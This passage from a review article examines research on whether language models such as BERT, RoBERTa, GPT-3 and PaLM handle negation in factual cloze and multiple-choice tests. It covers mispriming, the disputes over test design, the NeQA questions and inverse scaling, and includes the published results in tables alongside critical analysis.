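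$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1} \approx 0.9997$$

This model would handle the negation perfectly and still have a correlation of 99.97%. Changing the subject, by contrast, should reorder many words, because Newton's likely birthplaces differ from Einstein's. So a high correlation is weak evidence of failure, and the overlap and individual examples are more informative.

Template wording also helps keep the correlations high. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving BERT-large with only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, its predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with those it made with the subjects included. Two questions with nearly the same wording will therefore tend to produce similar lists of predicted answers, whatever they are about.

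### Mispriming

Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word before questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They called this mispriming, after "priming" in psychology, the effect of one stimulus on the response to the next. They expected a person to ignore "Talk?" and answer "fly", although they did not test this. BERT-large gave "talk" a probability of 82% and "fly" 8%.

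There were four versions, shown here with the question "Munich is located in ___":

- Version A adds a random word, such as "Dinosaurs?"
- Version B adds a correct answer to another question about the same relation, such as "Somalia?"
- Version C adds one of BERT-large's own highly ranked wrong answers, such as "Prussia?", if its probability was at least 30% below that of the correct answer.
- Version D uses the same words as version C but inserts 20 short, neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", before the question.

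Because BERT-large had answered all of these questions correctly, the drop in precision is simply the percentage of correct answers that it lost.

| Source | A | B | C | D | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, birthplace | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 386 |
| Google-RE, birth date | 72.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 25 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 14.8 | 47.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 88 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 | 661 |
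| T-REx, many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 | 7,034 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 | 2,774 |
| ConceptNet | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 | 146 |
| SQuAD | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 | 51 |

Version C lowered accuracy the most, as expected, because it uses words to which BERT-large already assigned high probability. The 20 neutral sentences helped somewhat on most sources, but always by less than 20 percentage points. Kassner and Schütze regard version A as a sanity check and conclude that an extra word does not by itself confuse the model. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because the model still lost about a fifth of its correct answers on many-to-one relations and half of them on ConceptNet when the words were random.

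Some of the more difficult words did not change BERT-large's answer. It still completed "Quran is a ___ text" with "religious" when "Secular?" came first. A more natural sentence could also lead to an error. For "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", it predicted "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

From the two experiments together, Kassner and Schütze thought that BERT might be matching the question to similar sentences in its training text, or to words it had just seen, without having learned any facts. On this view, BERT ignores "not" because "Quran" and "religious" go together whether or not the sentence is negated. They also suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text, so they trained a version of BERT on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences.

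### Does a distracted model lack the fact?

Other work supports the idea that BERT's correct answers often come from associations. *E-BERT* (2019), a paper on improving how BERT handles named people and things, points out that people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, so a guess based on the name can earn a good score on LAMA. To find such cases, the researchers prompted BERT for the language in which "Jean" and "Marais" are common names. If it predicted French for either, they no longer accepted a correct answer about the actor Jean Marais's language as evidence that it had stored the fact.

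Cao and colleagues found that some of BERT-large's score came from the distribution of LAMA's answers. They built a similar set of questions in which each possible answer to a relation was equally common, and BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. They also found that the template "[X] was born in [Y]" retrieved where people worked correctly 40.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for "[X] used to work in [Y]". The first template presumably led BERT-large towards cities that were common answers in LAMA. This is also association, but between the answer and the wording of the question, whereas Kassner and Schütze emphasised the association between the answer and the subject.

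Mispriming is weaker evidence that BERT lacks facts, because a model may have stored the right answer and still give another one. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) paired each LAMA question with a passage about a different subject that contained a plausible wrong answer. When they joined the two as one text, BERT-large's precision fell by 12.4 percentage points, or about 40% of its original score. When they marked the passage and question as separate segments, precision fell by only 0.5 points, so the same model could still give most of its original answers with the misleading passage present. BERT had been trained to judge whether one passage follows another, among other tasks, and it classified few of the misleading passages as belonging with the question.

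A misleading word can also change BERT's answer without being copied into it. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, compared the effects of related and unrelated words. For "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 78% after the unrelated word "meteorite". After "pork", neither "bacon" nor "pork" was among its top five predictions. Related words tended to help when the sentence left many possibilities open and to interfere when it strongly suggested a particular word. Most LAMA questions that BERT answers confidently are probably of the second kind.

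Newer models show a similar weakness. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that putting "Asia." before "Greece is located on the continent of ___" distracted Llama-3.1-8B, an autoregressive model from Meta. In their experiments, almost any word that had appeared earlier in the text became more probable, even a randomly chosen one. They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier words to the position where the model makes its prediction. For questions about capitals, switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered the distracting word's average rank from about 38 to about 1,290. The correct capital ranked first with and without those heads. This suggests that the tendency to repeat words is at least partly separate from the model's store of facts, so a model that makes an error through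 repetition may still have the fact stored.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended this work to whole sentences and 26 models. In six of them, average accuracy on LAMA-style questions fell from 74.1% to 55.9% after a true sentence about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. It fell to 46.5% after a false sentence about the same subject, such as "Tokyo is part of France". Instruction-tuned versions also lost accuracy, but less than the originals. Larger models were generally less likely to repeat the sentence, but when it was false, the tendency to repeat it rose slightly with size.

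### No option to abstain

Kassner and Schütze say a key problem with LAMA is that it gives models no way to decline a question. Kassner later told Quanta Magazine that being able to abstain is "very important".

Overlap is most misleading when the model has no strong preference, because it counts these cases the same as any other. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", BERT-large's top answer in the original LAMA test was "Hess", with a probability of about 0.1%. It would be a mistake to treat such a word as the model's belief, or to read much into whether it stays the same after "not" is added.

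BERT-large gave 82% probability to a word that makes "A beagle is not a type of ___" false, although thousands of words would make it true, so the lack of an alternative does not explain this prediction. Nor does it explain the high probability of "talk" after "Talk? Birds can ___", although that may be a reasonable guess about the text, since writers who begin with a word often repeat it.

A model could be made to abstain by discarding every answer below a certain probability. This has some promise for affirmative questions, because Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT-large was more often right when it assigned its answer a higher probability. Kassner and Schütze found that probabilities were generally somewhat lower for negated questions, but that no threshold separated the correct affirmative answers from the incorrect negated ones. A threshold low enough to accept "Toyota" as the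 owner of Lexus, at 25%, would also accept the statement that Platonism is not named after Plato, at 79%.

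## The dispute over whether the first tests were fair, 2022 to 2023

Ettinger found that BERT never preferred the true ending of a simple negated sentence, but the test had only 18 pairs, so each pair accounted for more than five percentage points of the score. Some researchers thought 18 pairs were too few. Kassner and Schütze's test was much larger, but both tests used sentences that people rarely say, such as "A robin is not a tree". A model that has learned to predict what people write could do badly on such sentences without misunderstanding "not".

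### More models on the same 18 pairs

Lialin and colleagues gave Ettinger's sentences to more models and reproduced BERT's scores on the negation items. The new models included RoBERTa, a masked language model much like BERT but trained on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. They also included DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and T5, which writes the missing text instead of choosing one token for the gap.

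Only BERT and DistilBERT never preferred the true ending of a simple negated sentence. The table shows some of the published percentages as numbers of sentences.

| Model | Affirmative, out of 18 | Negated, out of 18 | Total, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| DistilBERT | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| RoBERTa-large | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| ALBERT-xlarge (version 1) | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| T5-xl | 12 | 5 | 17 |
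| GPT-2 base | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-Neo, a reimplementation of GPT-2 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The total scores suggest that RoBERTa-large handles negation no better than BERT-large, even though it did better on the negated sentences. A model that ignored "not" would choose the same word in both halves of a pair, so it would get exactly one half right each time and score 18 in total. A model that handled "not" correctly would score 36. All 22 models in the full results scored between 15 and 20. Those that did better than BERT on negated sentences generally did worse on affirmative ones, as one would expect if they were worse at identifying categories and no better at handling "not".

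Lialin and colleagues noticed this problem in ALBERT-xlarge, which answered "vegetable" for the ant both times and changed its top answer on only 5.5% of pairs. RoBERTa-large changed its top answer on 33% of pairs, and they took this as a sign that masked language models might be able to learn sensitivity to negation.

These two percentages are uncertain. A follow-up paper by Shivagunde and colleagues, which shares three authors with the first, reports 55.6% for ALBERT-xlarge and 50.0% for RoBERTa-large on the same 18 pairs. A misplaced decimal point could explain the difference between the ALBERT figures, 5.5% (one pair) and 55.6% (ten pairs), but not the difference between the RoBERTa figures. If the later figures are right, ALBERT-xlarge changed its answer slightly more often than RoBERTa-large, and the contrast between them disappears.

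Another task from the same study gives better evidence for RoBERTa-large. Models chose between "not" and "really" in sentences like "It was ___ a fracture, it was really a break". RoBERTa-large was right 74.4% of the time and BERT-large 51.0%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.2%. The result suggests that RoBERTa-large had learned something about when writers use "not", although the task did not test facts.

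### From 18 pairs to 1,520

Shivagunde and colleagues addressed the test's small size by building two larger tests with the same sentence pattern. For the first, they created 770 sentence pairs by inserting nouns and categories from a 1969 collection of category norms into the template "A/An [subject] is a/an [category]". The negated sentence in each pair uses a different category, as in "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree".

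They had GPT-3 write the second set. Each request contained an instruction and four example pairs chosen at random. They generated 12,000 sentences and rejected 87.5% of them, mostly because they were duplicates. Others were false or had their terms reversed, such as "A flower is a rose". The remaining 750 pairs are less varied than the template pairs, with almost three times as many sentences about animals as about trees or drinks.

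The researchers tested 22 models. The table shows the answer change rate for some of them, in per cent.

| Model | Original 18 pairs | 770 template pairs | 750 GPT-3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.7 | 53.5 | 35.9 |
| BERT-large | 33.3 | 53.5 | 40.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.0 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| T5-large | 50.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| T5-xl | 66.7 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 44.4 | 59.0 | 71.9 |
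| GPT-3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The rate for BERT-base rose from 16.7% to 53.5% on one new set and 35.9% on the other. Shivagunde and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are highly sensitive to negation and that the small test might have skewed earlier findings.

Eighteen pairs give only a rough estimate. BERT-base changed its answer on 3 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 41% for the true rate. The 35.9% is within that range, so chance could explain its difference from the original figure, but the 53.5% is outside it. The two new sets are almost the same size, yet their results for BERT-base differ by nearly 18 percentage points, which is far too much to be chance. The choice of nouns and categories evidently matters a great deal, and using a larger set doesn't remove that problem.

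### Changed answers and correct answers

The more serious problem is that a changed answer may still be wrong. BERT-large, for example, switched from "bird" to "robin" after "A robin is not a". Shivagunde and colleagues measured accuracy only on the affirmative sentences, so their results can't show whether BERT's new answers to the negated ones were true. BERT-base could change its answer on 53.5% of pairs and still never prefer the true category.

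Many of the original answers were also unexpected. BERT-base's top word matched the expected category in only 28.5% of the affirmative template sentences and 18.8% of the GPT-3 ones. Some of its other answers may have been true, because a robin is an animal as well as a bird. Two people who completed the same sentences matched the expected word only 58.5% and 45.5% of the time on average. A change from one unexpected word to another is little evidence of whether the model used "not" to rule out a fact.

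The template could also have changed some answers by itself. If the affirmative category is "insect" and the negated one is "tree", the affirmative sentence has "an" before the gap and the negated sentence has "a". Ettinger had shown that BERT's predictions depend strongly on that article, so its answers to the two sentences could differ even if "not" had no effect.

### Could random sampling explain GPT-3's 100%?

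GPT-3 changed its answer on every pair in all three sets, with and without an added instruction. Random sampling is an obvious possible cause. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for the service that provides such models, gives a default temperature of 1. At that setting, the program draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one, so identical requests can return different words.

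The size of this effect depends on the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose that a model ignores "not" and gives "bird" a probability of 0.60 in both sentences, with the other 0.40 spread evenly over 40 words. At a temperature of 1, two random draws differ about 64% of the time, so the model would appear highly sensitive to negation. At a temperature of 0.5, which Shivagunde and colleagues give for their evaluation, the logits double, which has the effect of squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. The probability of "bird" rises to about 0.99, and the two draws differ only about 2% of the time.

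Sampling can inflate the rate but is unlikely to push it to exactly 100%. Even if each pair had only a 1% chance of producing the same word twice, the probability of no repeats in 1,520 pairs would be about one in four million. Shivagunde and colleagues also had the service return a list of the five most probable tokens. If they took GPT-3's top answer from that list, sampling had no effect.

Good understanding of negation doesn't convincingly explain the 100% result either. GPT-3's top word matched the expected category in only about 27% of affirmative sentences, and a model that understood negation perfectly could still repeat a word in the negated sentence if it was wrong in the affirmative one. A fault in processing the replies, such as comparing whole records instead of single words, would produce exactly 100% every time, but this explanation is only a guess. T5-large's rate of exactly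 0.0% on the GPT-3 pairs also looks like a fault, since the next smaller T5 model scored 33.5% and the next larger one 70.0%. It is safest not to rely on either result.

### Would anyone say it?

The new sets did not address the second objection, because sentences like "A robin is not a tree" are still odd in a set of 770. Gubelmann and Handschuh give the most developed version of this objection and trace the disagreement to two traditions in the study of language.

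On the semantic view, "not" reverses the truth of a statement, and the result is true or false regardless of who says it or why. "Birds cannot fly" is false, so a model that completes "Birds cannot ___" with "fly" has made a mistake. Gubelmann and Handschuh place both Ettinger's test and Kassner and Schütze's in this tradition.

The pragmatic view emphasises how speakers use a sentence in a particular situation. People write "Birds cannot fly" in multiple-choice exams, in fiction, and in sarcastic replies to claims they think are obviously false. Gubelmann and Handschuh suggest that these situations may be more common than ones in which someone would say that birds cannot breastfeed, although only the second statement is true. A model that predicts "fly" may therefore be making a reasonable guess about what a writer would put after "Birds cannot". They hypothesised that models process negation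 well enough but cannot infer that the tester has something like a biology lesson in mind.

### A test that supplies its own context

To test this, Gubelmann and Handschuh wrote short texts in which the first sentence contains everything a model needs to know. One of them is about a printer called Jessica, and they constructed it in three steps:

1. They had RoBERTa-large complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". Its top answers were "draw" (21%), "write" (16%) and "travel" (15%).
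2. They put the top answer into a negated sentence: "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw."
3. They added "However, she does like to ___" and had the model fill the gap.

Any sensible verb fits except "draw", which would contradict the first sentence. The model would otherwise be most likely to predict "draw", so it has to take "doesn't" into account to avoid that answer. In the affirmative version, Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible", and the next sentence begins "So, she really does like to". "Draw" is a natural answer there, though not the only one.

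The researchers generated about 12 million sentences from 43 templates, common first names and 91 professions. They also made easier versions in which the verb in the first sentence ranked 51st or lower among the model's predictions.

They tested BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large, another model of the same period. They also tested versions of BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large that they had trained further on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a negation and a word such as "but" or "rather". The results varied considerably:

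- RoBERTa-large with the extra training did best. It repeated the verb in about 8% of negated texts and 52% of affirmative ones.
- BERT-base and BERT-large also repeated the verb less often after a negation. The further-trained BERT-large still repeated it almost 40% of the time when it was the model's own first choice, compared with about 2% for less probable verbs.
- DistilBERT showed no clear sensitivity to negation.
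- XLNet-large often predicted brackets or commas until it had the extra training, after which it did very well on the basic test.

The 8% for RoBERTa-large is an average. The rate was almost 14% when the forbidden verb was the model's first choice and below 3% when the verb was less probable. The first figure is more informative because the model was unlikely to predict the less probable verbs anyway.

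Gubelmann and Handschuh then tried to mislead the models by adding sentences such as "Many people, but not Jessica, like to draw." The further-trained RoBERTa-large erred in at most 12% of these cases, while XLNet-large's error rate rose from 8% to at least 43%. An irrelevant remark about the day of the week and the weather raised RoBERTa-large's error rate to 30%, more than the misleading sentences did.

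In another variation, the second sentence was about Cleopatra, who does not share the first person's dislikes. Both versions of RoBERTa-large then repeated the verb more than 85% of the time, so they had evidently not just learned to avoid any verb near a negation.

Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that their best model could fairly be said to understand negation. They considered their results strong support for the hypothesis that earlier models had struggled with context. However, "not" in the robin sentence conflicts with a fact that appeared many times in the model's training text, whereas the model has no stored facts about Jessica. Kletz and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge may outweigh "not" in sentences like the one about the robin. The Jessica test cannot distinguish this explanation from Gubelmann and Handschuh's, because it both provides a context and avoids a conflicting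 fact. The difference is important for factual questions, where the conflicting fact is always present.

### The same test without the extra clues

Kletz and colleagues accepted the idea of supplying a context but found faults in how the test did it. Its affirmative and negated texts differ in more than negation, and any of the other differences could change the model's answer. One text has "tries to draw as often as possible" and the other has "doesn't like to draw". "However" and "so" signal whether a contrast is coming, while "really" and "does" add emphasis.

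To find out how much "however" and "so" mattered, the researchers reran part of the experiment on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large without them, using each model's most probable verb. The table shows how often the models repeated the verb, in per cent.

| Second sentence | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated | RoBERTa-large, affirmative | RoBERTa-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to ___ | 24.6 | 3.3 | 44.2 | 27.3 |
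| She does like to ___ | 91.8 | 58.3 | 31.8 | 25.1 |
| She really likes to ___ | 99.6 | 73.6 | 94.1 | 25.3 |
| She really does like to ___ | 100.0 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 55.9 |

With every wording, both models repeated the verb less often after a negation, so to that extent the original result holds up. But BERT-large's error rate on the negated texts rose from 3.3% to 96.3% when the researchers added two words that do not make the forbidden verb any more acceptable. An average over all the wordings, like the one Gubelmann and Handschuh reported, does not show this change.

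Another fault in the original scoring is that it ignores the model's answers to the affirmative texts. When a doctor "tries to pad as often as possible", the model might predict that she likes to teach. If she "doesn't like to pad", it might predict that she likes to follow. The scoring counts the second answer as a success because it doesn't repeat "pad", but the first answer doesn't repeat it either, so there is no reason to attribute the success to the negation. With "does" in the second sentence, RoBERTa-large failed to repeat the verb in 68.2% of affirmative texts.

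### Adding "very" instead of "not"

Kletz and colleagues therefore built a stricter version around one pattern, "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." They kept a combination of name, profession and verb only if the model filled the gap with the verb from the first sentence. For BERT-large, about 18% of nearly 11 million combinations met this condition, and the researchers selected about 364,000 of them for the test. As a result, a model always repeats the verb in the original sentences, and each later change involves only one or two words.

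The table shows how often each model stopped repeating the verb after each change, in per cent.

| Change | Expected result | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She isn't happy to ___" | High | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "who doesn't like to smoke" | High | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both negations | Low | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "She is very happy to ___" | Low | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

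BERT-base almost always kept the forbidden verb, and "very" changed its answer far more often than "not" did. "Isn't" changed BERT-large's answer more often, in 44.7% of cases, but "very" changed it in 42.9%, even though being very happy to smoke does not conflict with liking to smoke. Almost any additional word might have had a similar effect, so the 44.7% is not good evidence that BERT-large responded to the meaning of the negation.

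BERT-large also failed a second control, a variant of the test that used either the same name in both sentences or two different names. If Judith likes to drink and Anna isn't happy to do something, that something could easily be drinking, so the negation should no longer matter much. BERT-large stopped repeating the verb in 41.1% of cases with one name and in 44.7% to 47.9% with two, so it was no less likely to stop when repeating the verb would not have caused a contradiction.

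RoBERTa-large performed better. With a negation in the first sentence, it stopped predicting the verb in 64.1% of cases when the names matched and in at most 10.8% when they differed. Kletz and colleagues concluded that only this model clearly showed some ability to capture the meaning of "not". But in the main test it still predicted the forbidden verb 35.3% of the time after "isn't happy to", and two negations together changed its answer more often than they should have.

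Calling the verb forbidden is perhaps a little strong. Someone who doesn't like to dance may be happy to do it for a friend, so a few of the repetitions may be defensible. "Very" is not perfectly neutral either, because "very happy to" often introduces an offer of help. Neither point accounts for the results of BERT-base, whose predictions hardly changed with "not" in either position.

### What remains of the early findings

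The broad claim that masked language models ignore negation proved false. BERT's top answers changed on a third to a half of the pairs in the larger tests, and RoBERTa-large could use "not" to avoid a particular verb, at least when no well-known fact was involved. Neither Ettinger nor Kassner and Schütze had tested RoBERTa, so their results should not have been applied to it.

The narrower finding about BERT held up much better. Lialin and colleagues reproduced BERT's score of 0 out of 18, and the larger sets did not measure whether its answers to negated sentences were true. Unnatural sentences cannot fully explain BERT's failures, because BERT-base also failed on texts about dancers and dentists that supplied all the necessary context.

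These models do carry information about whether a sentence contains "not", so a lack of that information cannot explain their insensitivity to negation either. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, trained small classifier programs to tell whether a sentence contained "not", using only the numbers that a model had computed for one other word in the sentence. Half of the sentences contained "not", so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right 74.3% of the time for BERT-base and 76.6% for RoBERTa-large. BERT-base thus carried nearly as much information about the presence of "not" as RoBERTa-large, but used it far less when predicting a word.

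There is little evidence that even RoBERTa-large takes account of "not" in factual sentences. It got 12 of Ettinger's 18 affirmative sentences right and 6 of the 18 negated ones, but a model that ignored "not" could have had the same scores. The texts used by Gubelmann and Handschuh and by Kletz and colleagues contain no facts about the world, so they cannot show whether the model would use "not" to reject something it had learned in training.

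## Negated multiple-choice questions and model size, 2022 to 2025

By 2022 Google had trained PaLM, an autoregressive language model with 540 billion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as BERT-large. Models generally did better on tests of knowledge and language as developers made them larger and trained them on more text. On several tests of negated questions, however, larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling.

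### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find tasks of this kind. Entrants submitted a set of test questions and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no first or second prizes, in particular because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that failure would matter outside a test.

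One of the 11 winners was NeQA, a set of 300 negated questions by Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang. They took an existing multiple-choice test, kept the questions that contained "is", and had a program insert "not" after it. One question reads "A beagle is not a type of ___?" and offers the options "A. dog" and "B. pigeon". Inserting "not" changes the correct answer from A to B. The model's answer is whichever letter it gives the higher probability as the next token, so the score is a true-completion preference for letters instead of words.

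Automatic negation produces some awkward questions, so the organisers had people answer a sample of at least 50. Their answers matched the key 98% of the time. The check mattered because a faulty answer key can produce inverse scaling by itself. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a true-or-false quiz with all its answers reversed would almost certainly show inverse scaling, since the most accurate models would get the lowest scores.

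The organisers compared models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. Small models scored about 50% on NeQA, as they would by guessing. Beyond roughly $10^{22}$ operations, many families of models scored below 50%, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all of Anthropic's models. The decline also occurred in Anthropic models that had been further trained with human feedback to make them helpful assistants. Anthropic's standard models of every size also got worse at NeQA during training, as they processed more text.

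A model that scores well below 50% on two-option questions has to know which option goes with the subject and choose it when the other is correct. Guessing cannot explain such a score, because someone who guessed the answers to 300 of these questions would score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time.

### The distractor-task account

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. In NeQA, the distractor task is to answer the question as if "not" were absent. A small model cannot handle the multiple-choice format or has not learned what a beagle is, so it does neither task and scores about 50%. A larger model has learned that a beagle is a dog, so it does the distractor task and chooses A, which would be correct without "not". If a still larger model could also take "not" into account, its score would rise again, and the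 graph of accuracy against size would be U-shaped.

On this account, the small models handle negation no better than the large ones. They lose fewer marks for ignoring "not" because they don't know the answers that "not" rules out. The falling scores therefore don't show that sensitivity to negation declines with size.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the contest's questions and scoring to look for the predicted recovery in PaLM. The largest version of PaLM took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest.

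| PaLM version | Training operations | Accuracy on NeQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 43.7% |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 46.3% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29.0% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40.0% |

They classify this as U-shaped scaling. The rise from 29% to 40% is 33 questions, more than chance would normally produce. But the largest model still chose the wrong option for 180 of the 300 questions, and McKenzie and colleagues note that it did worse than the smallest one. The U shape also depends heavily on individual scores. In an early version of their paper, Wei and colleagues accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on NeQA and another task, so they reported one U-shaped task too few.

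Putting one solved negated question before each test question raised the largest model's score to 52.7%, but the 62-billion-parameter model still scored only 34.7%. Wei and colleagues also favour the distractor-task account, but they call it speculative and did not test it.

### A larger test with the same name

Zhou and Zhang later expanded their test with other researchers at Stanford University. The new version, presented in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), is also called NeQA but has 1,718 questions. Of these, 1,218 come from Kassner and Schütze's negated fact probes and 500 from the multiple-choice test that supplied the original 300. In the fact-probe questions, the option that makes the negated sentence true is the misleading word from the mispriming experiment. For example, "Child does not want?" has the options "love" and "marriage", and "marriage"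 is scored as correct.

The scaling experiments used only 100 of the 1,718 questions, drawn at random from 944 in groups on which larger models clearly did better when the question was not negated. This selection was meant to make any trend easier to see. The results therefore show what happens to negated questions when models gain the relevant knowledge as they grow, but not how often that happens.

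The excluded question groups support the distractor-task account. Larger GPT-3 models were not much better than smaller ones at the original questions from Google-RE and SQuAD, and not much worse at the negated versions. Ignoring "not" lowers a model's score on the negated questions only if the model can answer the original ones.

Some of the 100 questions are strange. "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?" offers "baku" and "kidnapped", and "Birds cannot?" offers "fly" and "ulster". A person can find the intended answer by elimination, but the resulting sentence is unnatural. A few of the answers are also doubtful. The key lists the National Film Board of Canada as working in animation but not in art, although animation is a form of art. Zhang and colleagues compared plausible words for the other option, such as "Microsoft" for "Apple is not made by", with irrelevant ones, such as "air", and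 found that the choice had little effect on the trend.

The four original GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33% without any solved examples in the prompt. The largest drop was between the 1.3-billion and 6.7-billion models, which were trained with 2.3 × 10²¹ and 1.2 × 10²² operations, according to Wei and colleagues. The drop therefore occurred at about the same amount of training computation as in the contest.

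OpenAI's later models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 56% and 71%. OpenAI had not disclosed their sizes, so this recovery is not clear evidence about the effect of size. Instruction tuning cannot fully explain it either, because the earlier text-davinci-001 had already been trained on human-written examples of good answers and scored only 31%. Text-davinci-002 was derived from a different model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 had further training based on a model of which answers people prefer. Any of these changes could have improved the scores.

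Scores fell less between the smallest and largest models from two other companies, from 44% to 38% for Cohere and from 59% to 49% for AI21 Labs. Zhang and colleagues count both as inverse scaling, but with 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the declines are weak evidence of a trend.

Inverse scaling also depended on the kind of negation. GPT-3 showed no clear inverse scaling when the negation was a prefix, as in "unable", or changed "can" to "cannot". Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because these forms replace a word instead of adding one.

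Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on these questions to 65% for the largest GPT-3 and 98% for text-davinci-003. The prompts included solved examples that showed the model how to answer the question without "not" and then switch to the other option. The same method raised the largest PaLM's accuracy on the contest's questions to 89%.

### Splitting the task in two

Zhang and colleagues turned the distractor-task account into a formula. It combines two skills that they measured separately, each with its own set of two-option questions:

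- $t_1$ is the model's accuracy on the original questions, such as "Child wants?"
- $t_2$ is its accuracy at saying whether two sentences, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", are the same or different.

The formula needs the probability that a model treats a negated sentence differently from the original, written $s_2$. Suppose that the model notices the difference with probability $s_2$ and otherwise guesses, in which case it is right half the time. Then

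$$t_2 = s_2 + \frac{1 - s_2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_2 = \frac{t_2 - 0.5}{0.5}$$

Now consider a negated question with two options. If the model takes account of "not", it switches to the option it would have rejected in the original question. This is correct whenever its original answer was correct, which has probability $t_1$. If it ignores "not", it repeats its original answer, which is correct only if that answer was wrong, with probability $1 - t_1$. Assuming that noticing "not" has nothing to do with knowing the answer, the accuracy on negated questions is

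$$t = t_1 s_2 + (1 - t_1)(1 - s_2)$$

Rearranging this gives a more revealing form:

$$t - 0.5 = 2\,(t_1 - 0.5)(s_2 - 0.5)$$

If a model knows more than half the answers and $s_2$ is below one half, its accuracy on negated questions is below 50%. Learning more facts lowers accuracy while $s_2$ is below one half and raises it once $s_2$ is above one half. If knowledge grows steadily with model size while $s_2$ stays near zero and then rises quickly, accuracy falls and then recovers. Zhang and colleagues suggested that $s_2$ rises late because negated text is rare in training data, and supported this by training small models on data with different proportions of negated text.

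The table compares the observed scores with those the formula predicts from the published values of $t_1$ and $t_2$. The last column shows how the models did when the prompt contained a few solved negated questions.

| Model | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | Predicted | Observed | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
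| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The formula gets the direction right, predicting scores well below 50% for the largest GPT-3 and text-davinci-001, and above 50% for the two later models. Chance could explain the difference between the predicted 27% and the observed 33% for the largest GPT-3. But the predictions for the three text-davinci models are off by 17, 29 and 22 percentage points, which is far too much for chance. Zhang and colleagues say they meant the analysis to explain the shape of the trends, not to predict exact scores.

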